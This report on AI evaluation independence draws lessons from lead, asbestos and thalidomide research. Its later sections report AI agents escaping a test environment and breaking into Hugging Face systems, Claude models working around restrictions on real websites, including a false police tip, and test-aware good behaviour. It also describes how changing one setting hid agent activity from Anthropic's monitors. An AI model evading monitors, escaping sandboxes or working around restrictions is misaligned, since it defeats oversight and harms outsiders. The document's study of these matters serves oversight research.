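Patterson said that visitors from Ethyl tried to buy him with research money. After that meeting, the Public Health Service did not renew his contract, the American Petroleum Institute ended another, and trustees of his university asked his department chairman to dismiss him. The timing looks suspicious, but it doesn't establish why each funder left. He found other support and later confirmed his findings in polar ice and deep-sea sediment.

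Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician, tested the other half of Kehoe's theory, that lead was harmless below a threshold. Federal money for research on lead in children became available after 1970, and he used it to collect milk teeth from more than 2,000 children. Lead builds up in teeth over years, whereas a blood test mostly reflects recent exposure. In 1979 he and his colleagues reported that children with more lead in their teeth had IQs roughly five points lower on average, though they showed no obvious symptoms.

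If IQ scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15, lowering every child's score by five points roughly doubles the share below 70, from 2.3% to 4.8%. The lead industry dismissed a five-point loss as small, which it may be for one child. Later researchers found harm at blood lead levels of about 5 micrograms per decilitre, a twelfth of Kehoe's threshold for children.

Patterson and Needleman got further than Kehoe's earlier critics because they collected evidence that didn't depend on him. A committee could not have learned from Kehoe's records what lead levels had been in 1700, or how his apparently healthy subjects would have done on an IQ test.

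Independent experts were still scarce. When the EPA asked the National Research Council for an independent assessment of airborne lead, several members of the panel had ties to the industry, which worried Bridbord and Hanson. While Hanson was drafting the rule, a lobbyist for a maker of lead additives offered him a job at a much higher salary.

### The paragraph on tumours

The asbestos industry controlled research findings more directly. In 1936 a group of asbestos companies agreed to pay for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, a leading centre for research on dust diseases. The agreement gave the companies ownership of the results and the right to decide whether to publish them.

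Leroy Gardner, the laboratory's director, had exposed mice to chrysotile, the most widely used kind of asbestos. In 1943 he told Johns-Manville, one of the sponsors, that 81.8% of one group had developed tumours. He died in 1946 before publishing his monograph on asbestos. Two years later the sponsors were reading a draft report of the experiments.

In 1948 Keasbey & Mattison, another asbestos company, sent its comments on the report to Vandiver Brown, Johns-Manville's lawyer. It called the report confidential and the property of those who had paid for the work. It considered the tumour experiments inconclusive and wanted the entire paragraph headed "Neoplasm" (a medical word for a tumour) deleted. In 1951 the laboratory's new director, Arthur Vorwald, and two colleagues published an abridged version that omitted the mouse tumours.

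The record of this case includes a draft containing the finding, the sponsor's request to remove it, and the published paper without it. The Bureau of Mines case has no comparable record.

### What Gardner's mice showed

Whether asbestos had caused the tumours is a separate question, which scientists were still debating in the 1990s. Schepers (1995), in *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries*, defended Gardner against Philip Enterline, who had suggested that the mice had only benign tumours of a kind that arises spontaneously. Gerrit Schepers later directed the laboratory and knew many of the people involved, so he was not neutral. But he printed Gardner's handwritten notes on the mice, so readers can check both positions against them.

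The notes cover 11 mice, nine of which had tumours. One tumour was certainly malignant, a large cancer of the left lung that had spread to the liver and spleen. Another mouse had tumours scattered through its abdomen. Gardner put a question mark after a third possible cancer and called a fourth "debatable". The rest look benign. So Enterline was wrong if he meant that all the tumours were harmless, but the notes don't support Schepers's claim that most of them were malignant.

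Gardner calculated that tumours were six times as common in these mice as in the same kind of mouse in the laboratory's other experiments, which implies a usual rate of about 14%. At that rate, nine or more tumours among 11 mice would occur by chance less than once in a million experiments. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but something other than asbestos could have caused the difference. Gardner had no control group living at the same time, and these mice were prone to cancer. The mice in the other experiments may have had fewer tumours because they died younger. Gardner knew of these weaknesses and asked the National Cancer Institute for money to repeat the work with cancer-resistant mice and proper controls.

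The laboratory eventually ran that experiment for the Quebec Asbestos Mining Association. After 14 months, 9.5% of 179 exposed mice had lung tumours, against 5.5% of 181 controls, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Schepers reports that by the time all the mice had died, tumours were 5.7 times as common in the exposed group as in the controls. He urged Vorwald to publish, but Vorwald never did, so nobody can check that figure.

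"Inconclusive" was thus a fair description of the 1948 evidence. But an inconclusive result that suggests cancer is a reason to publish it with its weaknesses and repeat the experiment quickly. By deleting the paragraph, the companies kept other laboratories from learning that there was a result to check.

The sponsors' control of the data may have mattered even more than the deletion. In 1949 Schepers, then a visitor from South Africa, came across a file at Saranac on 11 Quebec asbestos workers with cancer, two of them with mesothelioma. He went to Quebec, where doctors at the mining companies' clinics told him they knew of six lung cancers among about 6,000 current employees. They had never heard of the 11 cases in the Saranac file. The mining association's lawyer had brought this material to Gardner in confidence, and was also collecting cases among retired workers, whom the clinics did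 not follow. According to Schepers, Vorwald reprimanded him for telling the doctors, and the slides of the mice had disappeared from the files.

The American companies could hold back the evidence they had paid for, but evidence of the danger was available elsewhere. Britain's chief inspector of factories had reported in 1947 that 13.2% of people with asbestosis had cancer of the lung or its lining, ten times the share among people with silicosis, another dust disease.

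### Who sets the terms of an AI evaluation

Outsiders can test an unreleased AI model only if its developer lets them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers largely decide what outsiders assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public gets to read. The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the developer to judge when one is appropriate.

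Evaluators' access can be short and partial. SecureBio and METR each had only two or three weeks with recent models before release. Some evaluators have now worked inside the companies, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement in detail. In March 2026 one METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. The monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from one Anthropic product, so changing one setting relabelled an agent's activity and hid it from them. METR would have had little chance of finding that from outside.

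METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had a harder time at OpenAI that summer, when they investigated how OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI extended the visit from two days to six so they could follow up on open questions. But the researchers could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

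In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access an employee has. This would be a great improvement on two weeks with a finished model, but it would also bring evaluators closer to the people they assess. Kalkar and colleagues report that there are already tensions over what evaluators may publish.

Government institutes have more standing, but they too have relied on developers' cooperation. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. The ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) calls third-party evaluators crucial to the trusted adoption of AI, but its best-practice guidance can't require developers to give them access.

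The Canadian institute has proposed a sensible rule for publishing evaluations, summarised by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Evaluators should be as open as possible about the purpose and method of a test. They should withhold details that would help someone build a weapon, attack a computer system or train a model on the test, but the rule does not list embarrassment to the developer as a reason to withhold anything.

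*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) rates ten African evaluation projects on a scale of independence. Teams at the highest level control how a test is designed, run and published. Teams one level down control the design and publication but depend on computing or model access that somebody else can withdraw. By that standard, evaluators outside the developer can be at most partly independent before a release.

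### Who pays, and who works in the field

There are few evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues note that this group overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors, and that people on both sides often share social circles and ideas about which risks matter. They cite other researchers' worry that this will produce a "monoculture". The risk that everyone will overlook the same test is greater than the risk that someone will hide a result.

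Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures progress in AI, is unusually open about its income. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and describes a policy of asking, before accepting a project, whether Epoch will have full editorial independence. Epoch also discloses that it invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor companies. Donations are its main income, and about $48 million of the $50 million in listed donations since 2022 came from one foundation, Coefficient Giving. Epoch therefore depends on a single donor rather than on AI companies.

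AI has no equivalent of Kehoe, however. Several companies compete, and academics and government institutes run their own tests. Once a model is on sale, anyone can pay to use it and publish what they find. Patterson, by contrast, had to invent a way of measuring lead before he could challenge Kehoe. The sponsor has the most control in the weeks before release and over records that never leave the company.

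### FrontierMath and the choice of benchmark

In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. More than 60 mathematicians helped write it, and OpenAI paid for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the funding came to light only when OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model that December.

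Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions. Epoch was adding a set of 50 for which OpenAI would get only the problems. Epoch was free to test any model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Epoch asked for that permission before the November announcement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

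The agreement did allow Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch admits that it should have done so more systematically. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that most contractors had believed the questions and answers would stay fully private. Mathematicians might well have taken the job anyway, but they would have wanted to know that one of the companies being tested could read the answers.

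OpenAI has denied using the problems to train or guide o3. It announced a score of about 25%, but when Epoch tested the version released in April 2025, it scored about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, with more computing power and on a different set of problems, and any of these differences could account for a large part of the gap.

Epoch AI accepts in *What is Epoch* that OpenAI's exclusive access "diminished confidence" in the results for OpenAI's models. It has promised to own its future benchmarks and give every company the same access. The arrangement also hurt OpenAI, because a good score convinces fewer people when the company that earned it also owned the test.

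A developer can also pick which results to show. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It found that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if nobody cheats. If all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. In practice some versions really are better, and votes cast after release gradually correct the error. The site's operators disputed the study, and several of its authors worked for Cohere, a competing developer. Still, readers can correct for this inflation only if they know how many versions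 the developer tried.

### Audits required by law

Illinois has passed the first state law in the US to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. From 2028 each must "annually retain a third party" to check its compliance with the law's safety requirements, as Charnock and colleagues quote it. Kalkar and colleagues compare it with other American measures, including these:

| Measure | Status | Who must have an audit | Who approves the auditors |
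|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody named; they must be competent and financially independent |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Nobody | A state agency, for organisations that apply |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Nobody; a voluntary pilot | A state department, for up to five organisations |
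| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, every six months | US Department of Commerce |

The Illinois law will make it harder for a developer to publish a safety policy and then ignore it, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The law also requires each developer to write its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, so an auditor who checks compliance may have little to say about a harm that the framework leaves out. Under a similar rule in 1923, General Motors could have written a policy on leaded petrol that it would have had no trouble following.

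It also matters who decides what evaluators must look for under the law. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control over a model. It is reasonable for a law to begin with the worst cases, but leaded petrol would never have counted as an imminent risk, because it did its damage gradually, by lowering people's IQs by a few points.

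Several proposals would separate the payer from the evaluator. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. A shared fund would stop a company from rewarding a friendly evaluator, but the Forum belongs to the companies, so somebody else should choose the evaluators and the questions. Kalkar and colleagues want an administrator to distribute such a fund and an arbitrator to settle disputes about access. They would also let evaluators formally report that they had too little evidence to judge, so that a developer gains nothing by withholding records.

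Brundage (2026) points out that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supplies. Company audits are a mixed precedent. Companies usually pay their own auditors, who have missed some enormous frauds, but legal duties and professional standards can still make a paid audit worth having.

### What the developers can say in reply

Developers know the most about their models, so an evaluation without their help would often be worse. METR found that some of the weaknesses at Anthropic would have been very hard to spot without technical knowledge of the company's systems. Evaluators therefore have a strong reason to let a developer explain its systems, supply records and correct a draft. That reason doesn't extend to letting the developer approve the findings, because it can share everything it knows without deciding what the evaluator concludes.

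AI companies publish some of their own failures. OpenAI explained how it had missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, and Anthropic's system cards report results that make its models look worse. These disclosures deserve some credit, since neither Ethyl nor the asbestos companies did anything similar. But outsiders can't tell what share of the bad results is published, and a company can stop publishing them whenever it likes.

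The third reply is that independent scientists leave results unpublished too. Schachtman Law's *Irving Selikoff and the Right to Peaceful Dissembling* makes this case against Selikoff, the physician best known for exposing asbestos disease among insulation workers. The blogger obtained two unpublished studies by Selikoff and William Nicholson through asbestos litigation. One covered 1,918 shipyard employees, and he argues that it would have undermined expert testimony about cancer risks given in court on behalf of such workers.

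He is a partisan, and there may be an innocent explanation, since Selikoff and Nicholson warned in the manuscript that they had not followed the workers for long enough. But he is right that scientists can have reasons other than money for not publishing a result. Selikoff could not stop anyone else from studying shipyard workers and publishing the results, whereas the sponsors at Saranac held a veto over a whole laboratory's asbestos research. A duty to publish should apply to everyone, and registering each test before it starts would let readers see which results never appeared.

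### Telling a conflict of interest from a distorted result

A developer that pays for a test has a conflict of interest, which is a reason to check the result. Proving that the result is distorted requires something to compare it with. In the Saranac case, historians could compare the draft with the published paper. In the lead case, scientists could compare Kehoe's data with independent measurements. For Chatbot Arena, researchers could compare the number of versions tested with the number of scores published.

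AI evaluation partly resembles the lead and asbestos cases, because developers control access, often choose the questions, and sometimes decide what is published. The leaderboard case is the closest match, because developers kept unfavourable scores private, but the leaderboard measured popularity rather than safety. OpenAI's limits on access narrowed what METR and Redwood could investigate, but nobody has identified a finding they missed as a result. No public record yet shows an AI developer removing mention of a danger from an evaluator's report, as the asbestos companies did.

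### Terms to settle before the testing starts

An evaluator has the most bargaining power before signing, while the developer still wants to be able to announce an outside test. These terms would have prevented most of the problems above:

- The evaluator chooses the questions, writes them down before seeing the model, and may add tests if something unexpected turns up.
- The contract names the versions, tools and records that the evaluator will get, including a version without the usual refusals, and a minimum number of working days. If the developer replaces the model, the clock starts again.
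- The developer gives a written reason for each request it refuses, and the evaluator may publish the list of refusals.
- The developer has a fixed period, perhaps ten days, to comment on the draft. It may remove only material in agreed categories, such as instructions for weapons, security details and genuine trade secrets. The evaluator marks each removal and states whether it affects the conclusions.
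- The evaluator keeps its own data and may publish by a set date, whether or not the developer releases the model.
- The fee is fixed and doesn't depend on the findings. The evaluator may disclose the funding from the first day, and tells everyone who works on the test about it.
- The evaluator may report a serious danger to a regulator without asking the developer.
- The developer reports how many other versions and outside tests there were, including any whose results it did not publish.

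Charnock and colleagues recommend several similar protections, including giving the evaluator editorial control and the developer a narrow right to redact. They also suggest barring evaluators from taking jobs at certain companies for a period. This restriction protects the developer's secrets, and it would also make an evaluator less likely to go easy on a future employer.

An evaluator's fear of not being invited back is the hardest pressure to address with a contract clause. An agreement that covers the next three or four releases would help, because the developer could not drop the evaluator after one unfavorable report. Evaluators could also agree on minimum terms, so that a developer can't go to whoever asks for least.

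A small organisation probably won't get everything on this list. It can accept a short visit or limited records if its report describes those limits, since readers can then give the result less weight. It shouldn't give the developer a right to approve the report, because readers couldn't know what the developer had removed. If the developer insists on that right, the organisation should decline, as Henderson did, and test the model once it goes on sale.

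## Deciding on release with incomplete evidence

In September 1960 the FDA assigned the American application for thalidomide to Frances Kelsey, who had started work there the month before. Her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy case for a beginner. Under the federal drug law (U.S. Congress, 1938), the FDA had 60 days to refuse an application or postpone it in writing. If it did neither, the company could start selling the drug.

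### Kelsey's fourteen months

In an oral history published by the FDA, Kelsey recalls that someone prodded the reviewers on the fifty-ninth day of every application, for fear that one would slip through. She understood that this had happened once.

Two colleagues reviewed the application with Kelsey. The chemist, Lee Geismar, could read German and found mistakes in the company's translations. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, thought the animal results looked good but asked how much of the drug the animals had absorbed. Kelsey read the human studies, which were about 30 doctors' reports, most of them closer to testimonials than to research.

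The FDA told the American company, Richardson-Merrell, that its application was incomplete. The 60-day review period restarted each time Merrell sent more evidence, which happened several times, according to John Swann, a historian quoted in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024).

Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful tingling after taking thalidomide for a long time. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had seen the letter at about the same time but had not mentioned it in several phone calls. The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy, because a drug that could injure an adult within months might also harm a fetus exposed to it for up to nine months. She did not anticipate missing limbs. Merrell had only one study, of women late in pregnancy, and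 was unwilling to do another, but it agreed to say on the label that nobody knew whether the drug was safe in pregnancy.

Kelsey came closer to approving thalidomide than the usual story suggests. She says the nerve damage worried her more than the pregnancy question, and Merrell was willing to add a warning about pregnancy to the label too. They were still negotiating terms when Murray called on 30 November 1961 with the news from Germany. If the news had come a year later, thalidomide might well have been on sale in America with both warnings. The pregnancy warning would not have protected a woman who took the drug before she knew she was pregnant.

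### What the 1962 law changed

Companies already had to prove that their drugs were safe before the 1962 law that often gets the credit for requiring it. The 1938 law required the FDA to refuse a drug if the tests "do not show that such drug is safe", or if it had too little information to tell. Kelsey relied on those grounds. U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) changed what happened when the FDA failed to act, and extended the burden of proof to a drug's effectiveness and to its testing on people.

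| | 1938 law | 1962 law |
|---|---|---|
| If the FDA does nothing | The company may sell the drug from day 60 | The company may not sell it |
| Time for a decision | 60 days, or up to 180 if the FDA postpones | 180 days to approve the drug or offer a hearing |
| What the company must show | The drug is safe | The drug is safe, and well-controlled studies show that it works |
| Before tests on people | The company labels the drug as experimental | The FDA can require reports of earlier tests, including on animals |
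| Grounds for ending approval over safety | Evidence that the drug is unsafe | Also new evidence that leaves it "not shown to be safe" |

The first row matters most for AI evaluators because they still work under something like the older rule. Developers normally release a model on the planned date even if a test is unfinished. If SecureBio had needed another two weeks for its report on GPT-6.2 Astra, no American law would have required OpenAI to wait.

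### No evidence of harm and evidence of no harm

Murray answered the question about pregnancy by telling Kelsey that so many people had taken thalidomide that somebody would have noticed any problem.

A lack of reports is good evidence of safety if a harmful product would have produced reports, but almost nobody was in a position to report this harm. European doctors were already seeing more babies with malformed limbs and had not connected the malformations to a sedative the mothers had taken months earlier. Murray treated the lack of evidence of harm as evidence that the drug was safe. Kelsey says her objections rested largely on there being "no evidence that it was safe".

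OpenAI made the same mistake as Murray with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, when it treated good results on other tests as an answer to its staff's unease. OpenAI's own account describes the decision and why it went wrong.

AI companies have also followed Kelsey's rule. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give significant help to someone making a chemical or biological weapon. It applied stricter protections even though it had not shown that the model could do this. OpenAI took the same precaution two months later with ChatGPT agent. Both companies put the burden of proof on the claim that the model was safe. They could still release their models on the planned day because they responded to the missing evidence by adding filters rather than delaying release.

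### Harm before the decision

While Kelsey was holding up Merrell's application to sell thalidomide, the company gave away more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The doctors gave them to about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of whom were pregnant.

Merrell called this a clinical trial. *Orphans in the Market* explains that before 1962, a company could send an experimental drug to any qualified investigator as long as the label identified it. But Merrell's instructions to its salesmen described the drug as virtually ready for approval, and some doctors were told they didn't need to bother much with records. Many patients did not know the drug was experimental. When Kelsey asked who was testing it, Merrell listed 30 or 40 doctors. She learned about the other thousand or so only after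 the company withdrew its application.

The FDA eventually traced about 17 malformed children in the United States. Kelsey attributes about ten of them to Merrell's tablets and the rest to tablets from abroad. (The Embryo Project Encyclopedia attributes all 17 to Merrell's patients, which doesn't fit her account.)

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made a similar point about AI. Before a company releases a model, thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue its own goals while in use inside the company. A test shortly before release comes too late to prevent these harms. METR also argues that training a model is harder to undo than releasing it, because a company can switch off a public service, but thieves can steal a trained model for as long as it exists. METR therefore wants companies to forecast dangerous abilities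 before training begins and test for them before their own staff use the model widely.

The best evidence so far for METR's worry comes from testing itself. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, and the tip was marked as spam. The police were angrier about the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it.

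The false tip is only partly comparable to Merrell's samples. In both cases a product affected outsiders who had not agreed to be part of a test, and a decision about release could not have protected them. But Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025, so the tip shows that testing can do harm, but is not an example of harm from an unreleased model. The harm was also trivial compared with that from Merrell's samples.

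Congress responded to trials like Merrell's by adding a check before anyone gives a new drug to people. The equivalent for AI is a short review before a model gets internet access, company credentials or a large number of internal users. Evaluators should apply the same rule to their own work. After the October findings, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A sealed copy of a website is a safer place to test whether a model will ignore a restriction.

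### An invented example with 1,000 products

A reviewer deciding on release can mistakenly clear a harmful product or hold back a safe one. Suppose reviewers test 1,000 new products, 5% of which are harmful. They catch 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for AI models.

| | Harmful | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
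| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Cleared | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 865 products that the reviewers clear, 10 (about 1.2%) are harmful. Of the 135 they flag, 40 (about 30%) are harmful. Most warnings are false alarms, even though the review is fairly good, because far more products are safe than harmful.

Warnings deserve attention even though a developer may therefore be right that most come to nothing. Holding back all the flagged products stops 40 harmful ones and delays 95 safe ones, which is worthwhile if one harmful release does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as delaying one safe product. Holding back the cleared products as well would stop another 10 harmful ones and delay another 855 safe ones. That would be worthwhile only if a harmful release did at least about 86 times as much harm as a delay.

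Wrongly approving thalidomide could do far more harm than delaying it. Other sedatives were available, so each month of delay did patients very little harm, and Merrell's main complaint was that it would miss the Christmas season. Kelsey would have been right to wait even if she had thought serious harm quite unlikely.

In the same example, a weak review barely reduces the risk. If the test catches only 20% of the harmful products, 40 of them get through, and 4.5% of the cleared products are harmful, compared with 5% before testing. An AI model that recognises a test and behaves well for its duration could easily make a review this weak without changing the list of passed tests.

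Testing the flagged products again would reduce false alarms but release more harmful products. If the second test is just as accurate and makes its errors independently, it flags 32 of the 40 harmful products and 9 or 10 of the 95 safe ones. More than three-quarters of the products that fail twice are harmful. But eight harmful products pass the second test, so 18 reach the public instead of 10. A developer that keeps retesting each flagged model until it passes will release even more harmful ones.

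### How approved drugs turn out

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, and PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval* reprints their summary. Over a median of almost 12 years, 71 of the drugs (32%) were withdrawn for safety reasons, received a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on an American drug label) or were the subject of a public safety announcement. Only three (1.4%) were withdrawn.

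*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher share. Of 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2011 and 2020 on early signs of benefit, 36 (69%) later had some safety action. The two figures are not comparable, because this one also counts ordinary additions to label warnings. Only six of the 52 drugs got a new boxed warning, and two came off the market for safety reasons.

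Drugs for rare diseases show the same pattern. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* found that 69% of those approved from 1999 to 2018 had later safety changes, and 14.5% had serious ones. The FDA withdrew none of them permanently. It suspended one, a leukaemia drug that could cause life-threatening blood clots, and allowed it back two months later because its patients had few alternatives.

A rare side effect may show up only after hundreds of thousands of people have taken a drug, and adding a warning is often the right response, so these figures don't mean that a third or two-thirds of the approvals were mistakes. It makes more sense to see approval as permission to start learning from wider use. The FDA also accepts weaker evidence when the need is greater. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* reports that more than half of the products approved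 from 1980 to 2022 went through a faster route or had a special designation.

Downing and colleagues also compared drugs by how the FDA had reviewed them. Drugs approved shortly before the agency's deadline had nearly twice the rate of later safety events, while those reviewed in under 200 days had less than half, so quick review alone was not the problem. Evaluators who are still arguing about a result just before a launch should probably take this finding as a warning, although the drugs approved near the deadline may simply have been the hardest to judge.

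### False alarms and the cost of delay

Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The Precautionary Principle and False Alarms*, reviewed 88 cases that critics of caution had listed as false alarms and concluded that only four were regulatory false alarms. In most of the others, the risk was real, scientists were still arguing about it, or no regulator had acted on the warning.

The four included the American response to swine flu in 1976. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and the vaccine left a small number of them with a paralysing nerve disorder. Another was the sweetener saccharin, which carried a cancer warning in the United States for over 20 years because it caused tumours in rats. Researchers later found that the tumours depended on a process that doesn't occur in people.

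The striking result that four of the 88 cases were false alarms measures how good the critics' lists were, not what share of all restrictions are mistaken. False alarms are also hard to discover, because a product that stays off the market produces no record of the good it would have done. Hansen and Tickner wrote for a European Environment Agency report that argues for heeding early warnings, so they had little incentive to look for more false alarms.

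Slow drug approval has done more harm than false alarms of this kind. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a beta blocker that slows the heart and lowers blood pressure. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and took years longer to approve its main uses. Gieringer's *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985) estimated that FDA delays caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade, while the agency's extra caution saved 5,000 to 10,000 lives.

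Gieringer wrote for the journal of a libertarian think tank, and his wide range shows how much he had to guess. Philipson and colleagues (2008) had better data for their later study of a 1992 law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers. They estimated that the faster approvals were worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn from the market caused the loss of at most 56,000. The first figure is an economic benefit converted into years of life, not a count of patients saved. But even the lowest estimate of the gain was more than twice the highest estimate of the loss.

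When Kelsey joined the FDA, it had about a dozen medical officers for new drugs, several of them half-time. The 1992 law sped up reviews by funding more staff and left the standard of proof unchanged. AI developers could likewise pay for several outside teams to test a model at the same time, which would shorten the wait without weakening the test.

AI has had at least one arguable false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released the model nine months later, saying that it had seen no strong evidence that people had misused the smaller versions. The delay itself did very little harm, since few people had a use for GPT-2. But it also left some researchers with the impression that warnings about new models are publicity, which may have done more harm.

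### Who decides at the AI companies

AI companies decide for themselves whether to release a model. Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, a group of its safety staff advises, its executives decide, and a committee of its board can overrule them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer have made the decision. Google DeepMind uses internal councils. Outsiders may advise all three companies, but none has given an outsider the power Kelsey had to block a release.

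The thresholds mostly concern chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI calls an ability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. A company defines the thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, and then judges whether its safeguards are good enough to sell the model. The GPT-6 Astra launch, at the Critical level for cyberattacks, followed that sequence.

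Companies have also changed their rules over time:

- When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion as one of its categories of severe risk.
- In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that went with them. The standard no longer had to stop certain sophisticated insiders from stealing the model.
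- In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally if it could not make a more dangerous model safe enough. It replaced the promise with a mixture of its own plans and recommendations for the whole industry.

Some of these changes are defensible. A company that wrote its first policy in 2023 was guessing about models that did not exist yet, and keeping a bad rule for the sake of consistency would be foolish. The timing of the May 2025 change looks worse, because Anthropic knew by then what following the rule would take. Drug companies have to argue with the FDA about a standard of this kind, while Anthropic could make the change on its own.

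A rival's release can also lead a developer to relax its own safety requirements. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to reduce its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's earlier policy had a similar clause in a footnote, and the February 2026 version goes further by making competition a central reason for dropping the unilateral pause. Google DeepMind has said that its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

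There is a good argument for such clauses. If anyone can already get dangerous help from one model, withholding a second protects few people and deprives everyone else of a useful product. The argument is weakest when the second model is better than the first, which is usually the reason for releasing it. Such clauses also let the least careful company set the standard for the rest. An evaluator can check whether the rival's public model already gives the same dangerous help by running the same tasks on both models. If the new model does clearly better, the rival's release doesn't justify releasing it.

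### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Amodei said no incident had prompted these decisions.

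The 14-day wait responds to METR's argument by putting a gap between having a model and relying on it inside the company. It is only useful if somebody tests the model during that time and can extend the wait.

The pause on releases is closer to what Kelsey did. Anthropic is holding products back because its safeguards aren't good enough yet, without waiting for proof that the models have hurt anyone. It paused while its competitors were still releasing models, which is more than its February policy required. But Anthropic will also decide when the filters have improved enough, and that decision would be easier to trust if the company had published the test they need to pass.

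A single company's delay may not postpone dangerous AI by much. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues, as does all of its rivals' work. The delay may still be worthwhile for Anthropic's own models, the only ones it can make safer.

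### The dispute over an FDA for AI

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that the government was considering requiring advanced AI models to be "proven safe" before release, as the FDA requires of drugs. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then distanced the administration from the idea, according to *Out of Control*. In July the outgoing AI adviser Sriram Krishnan ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Two weeks later, PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026) reported that officials were exploring a regulator for AI safety.

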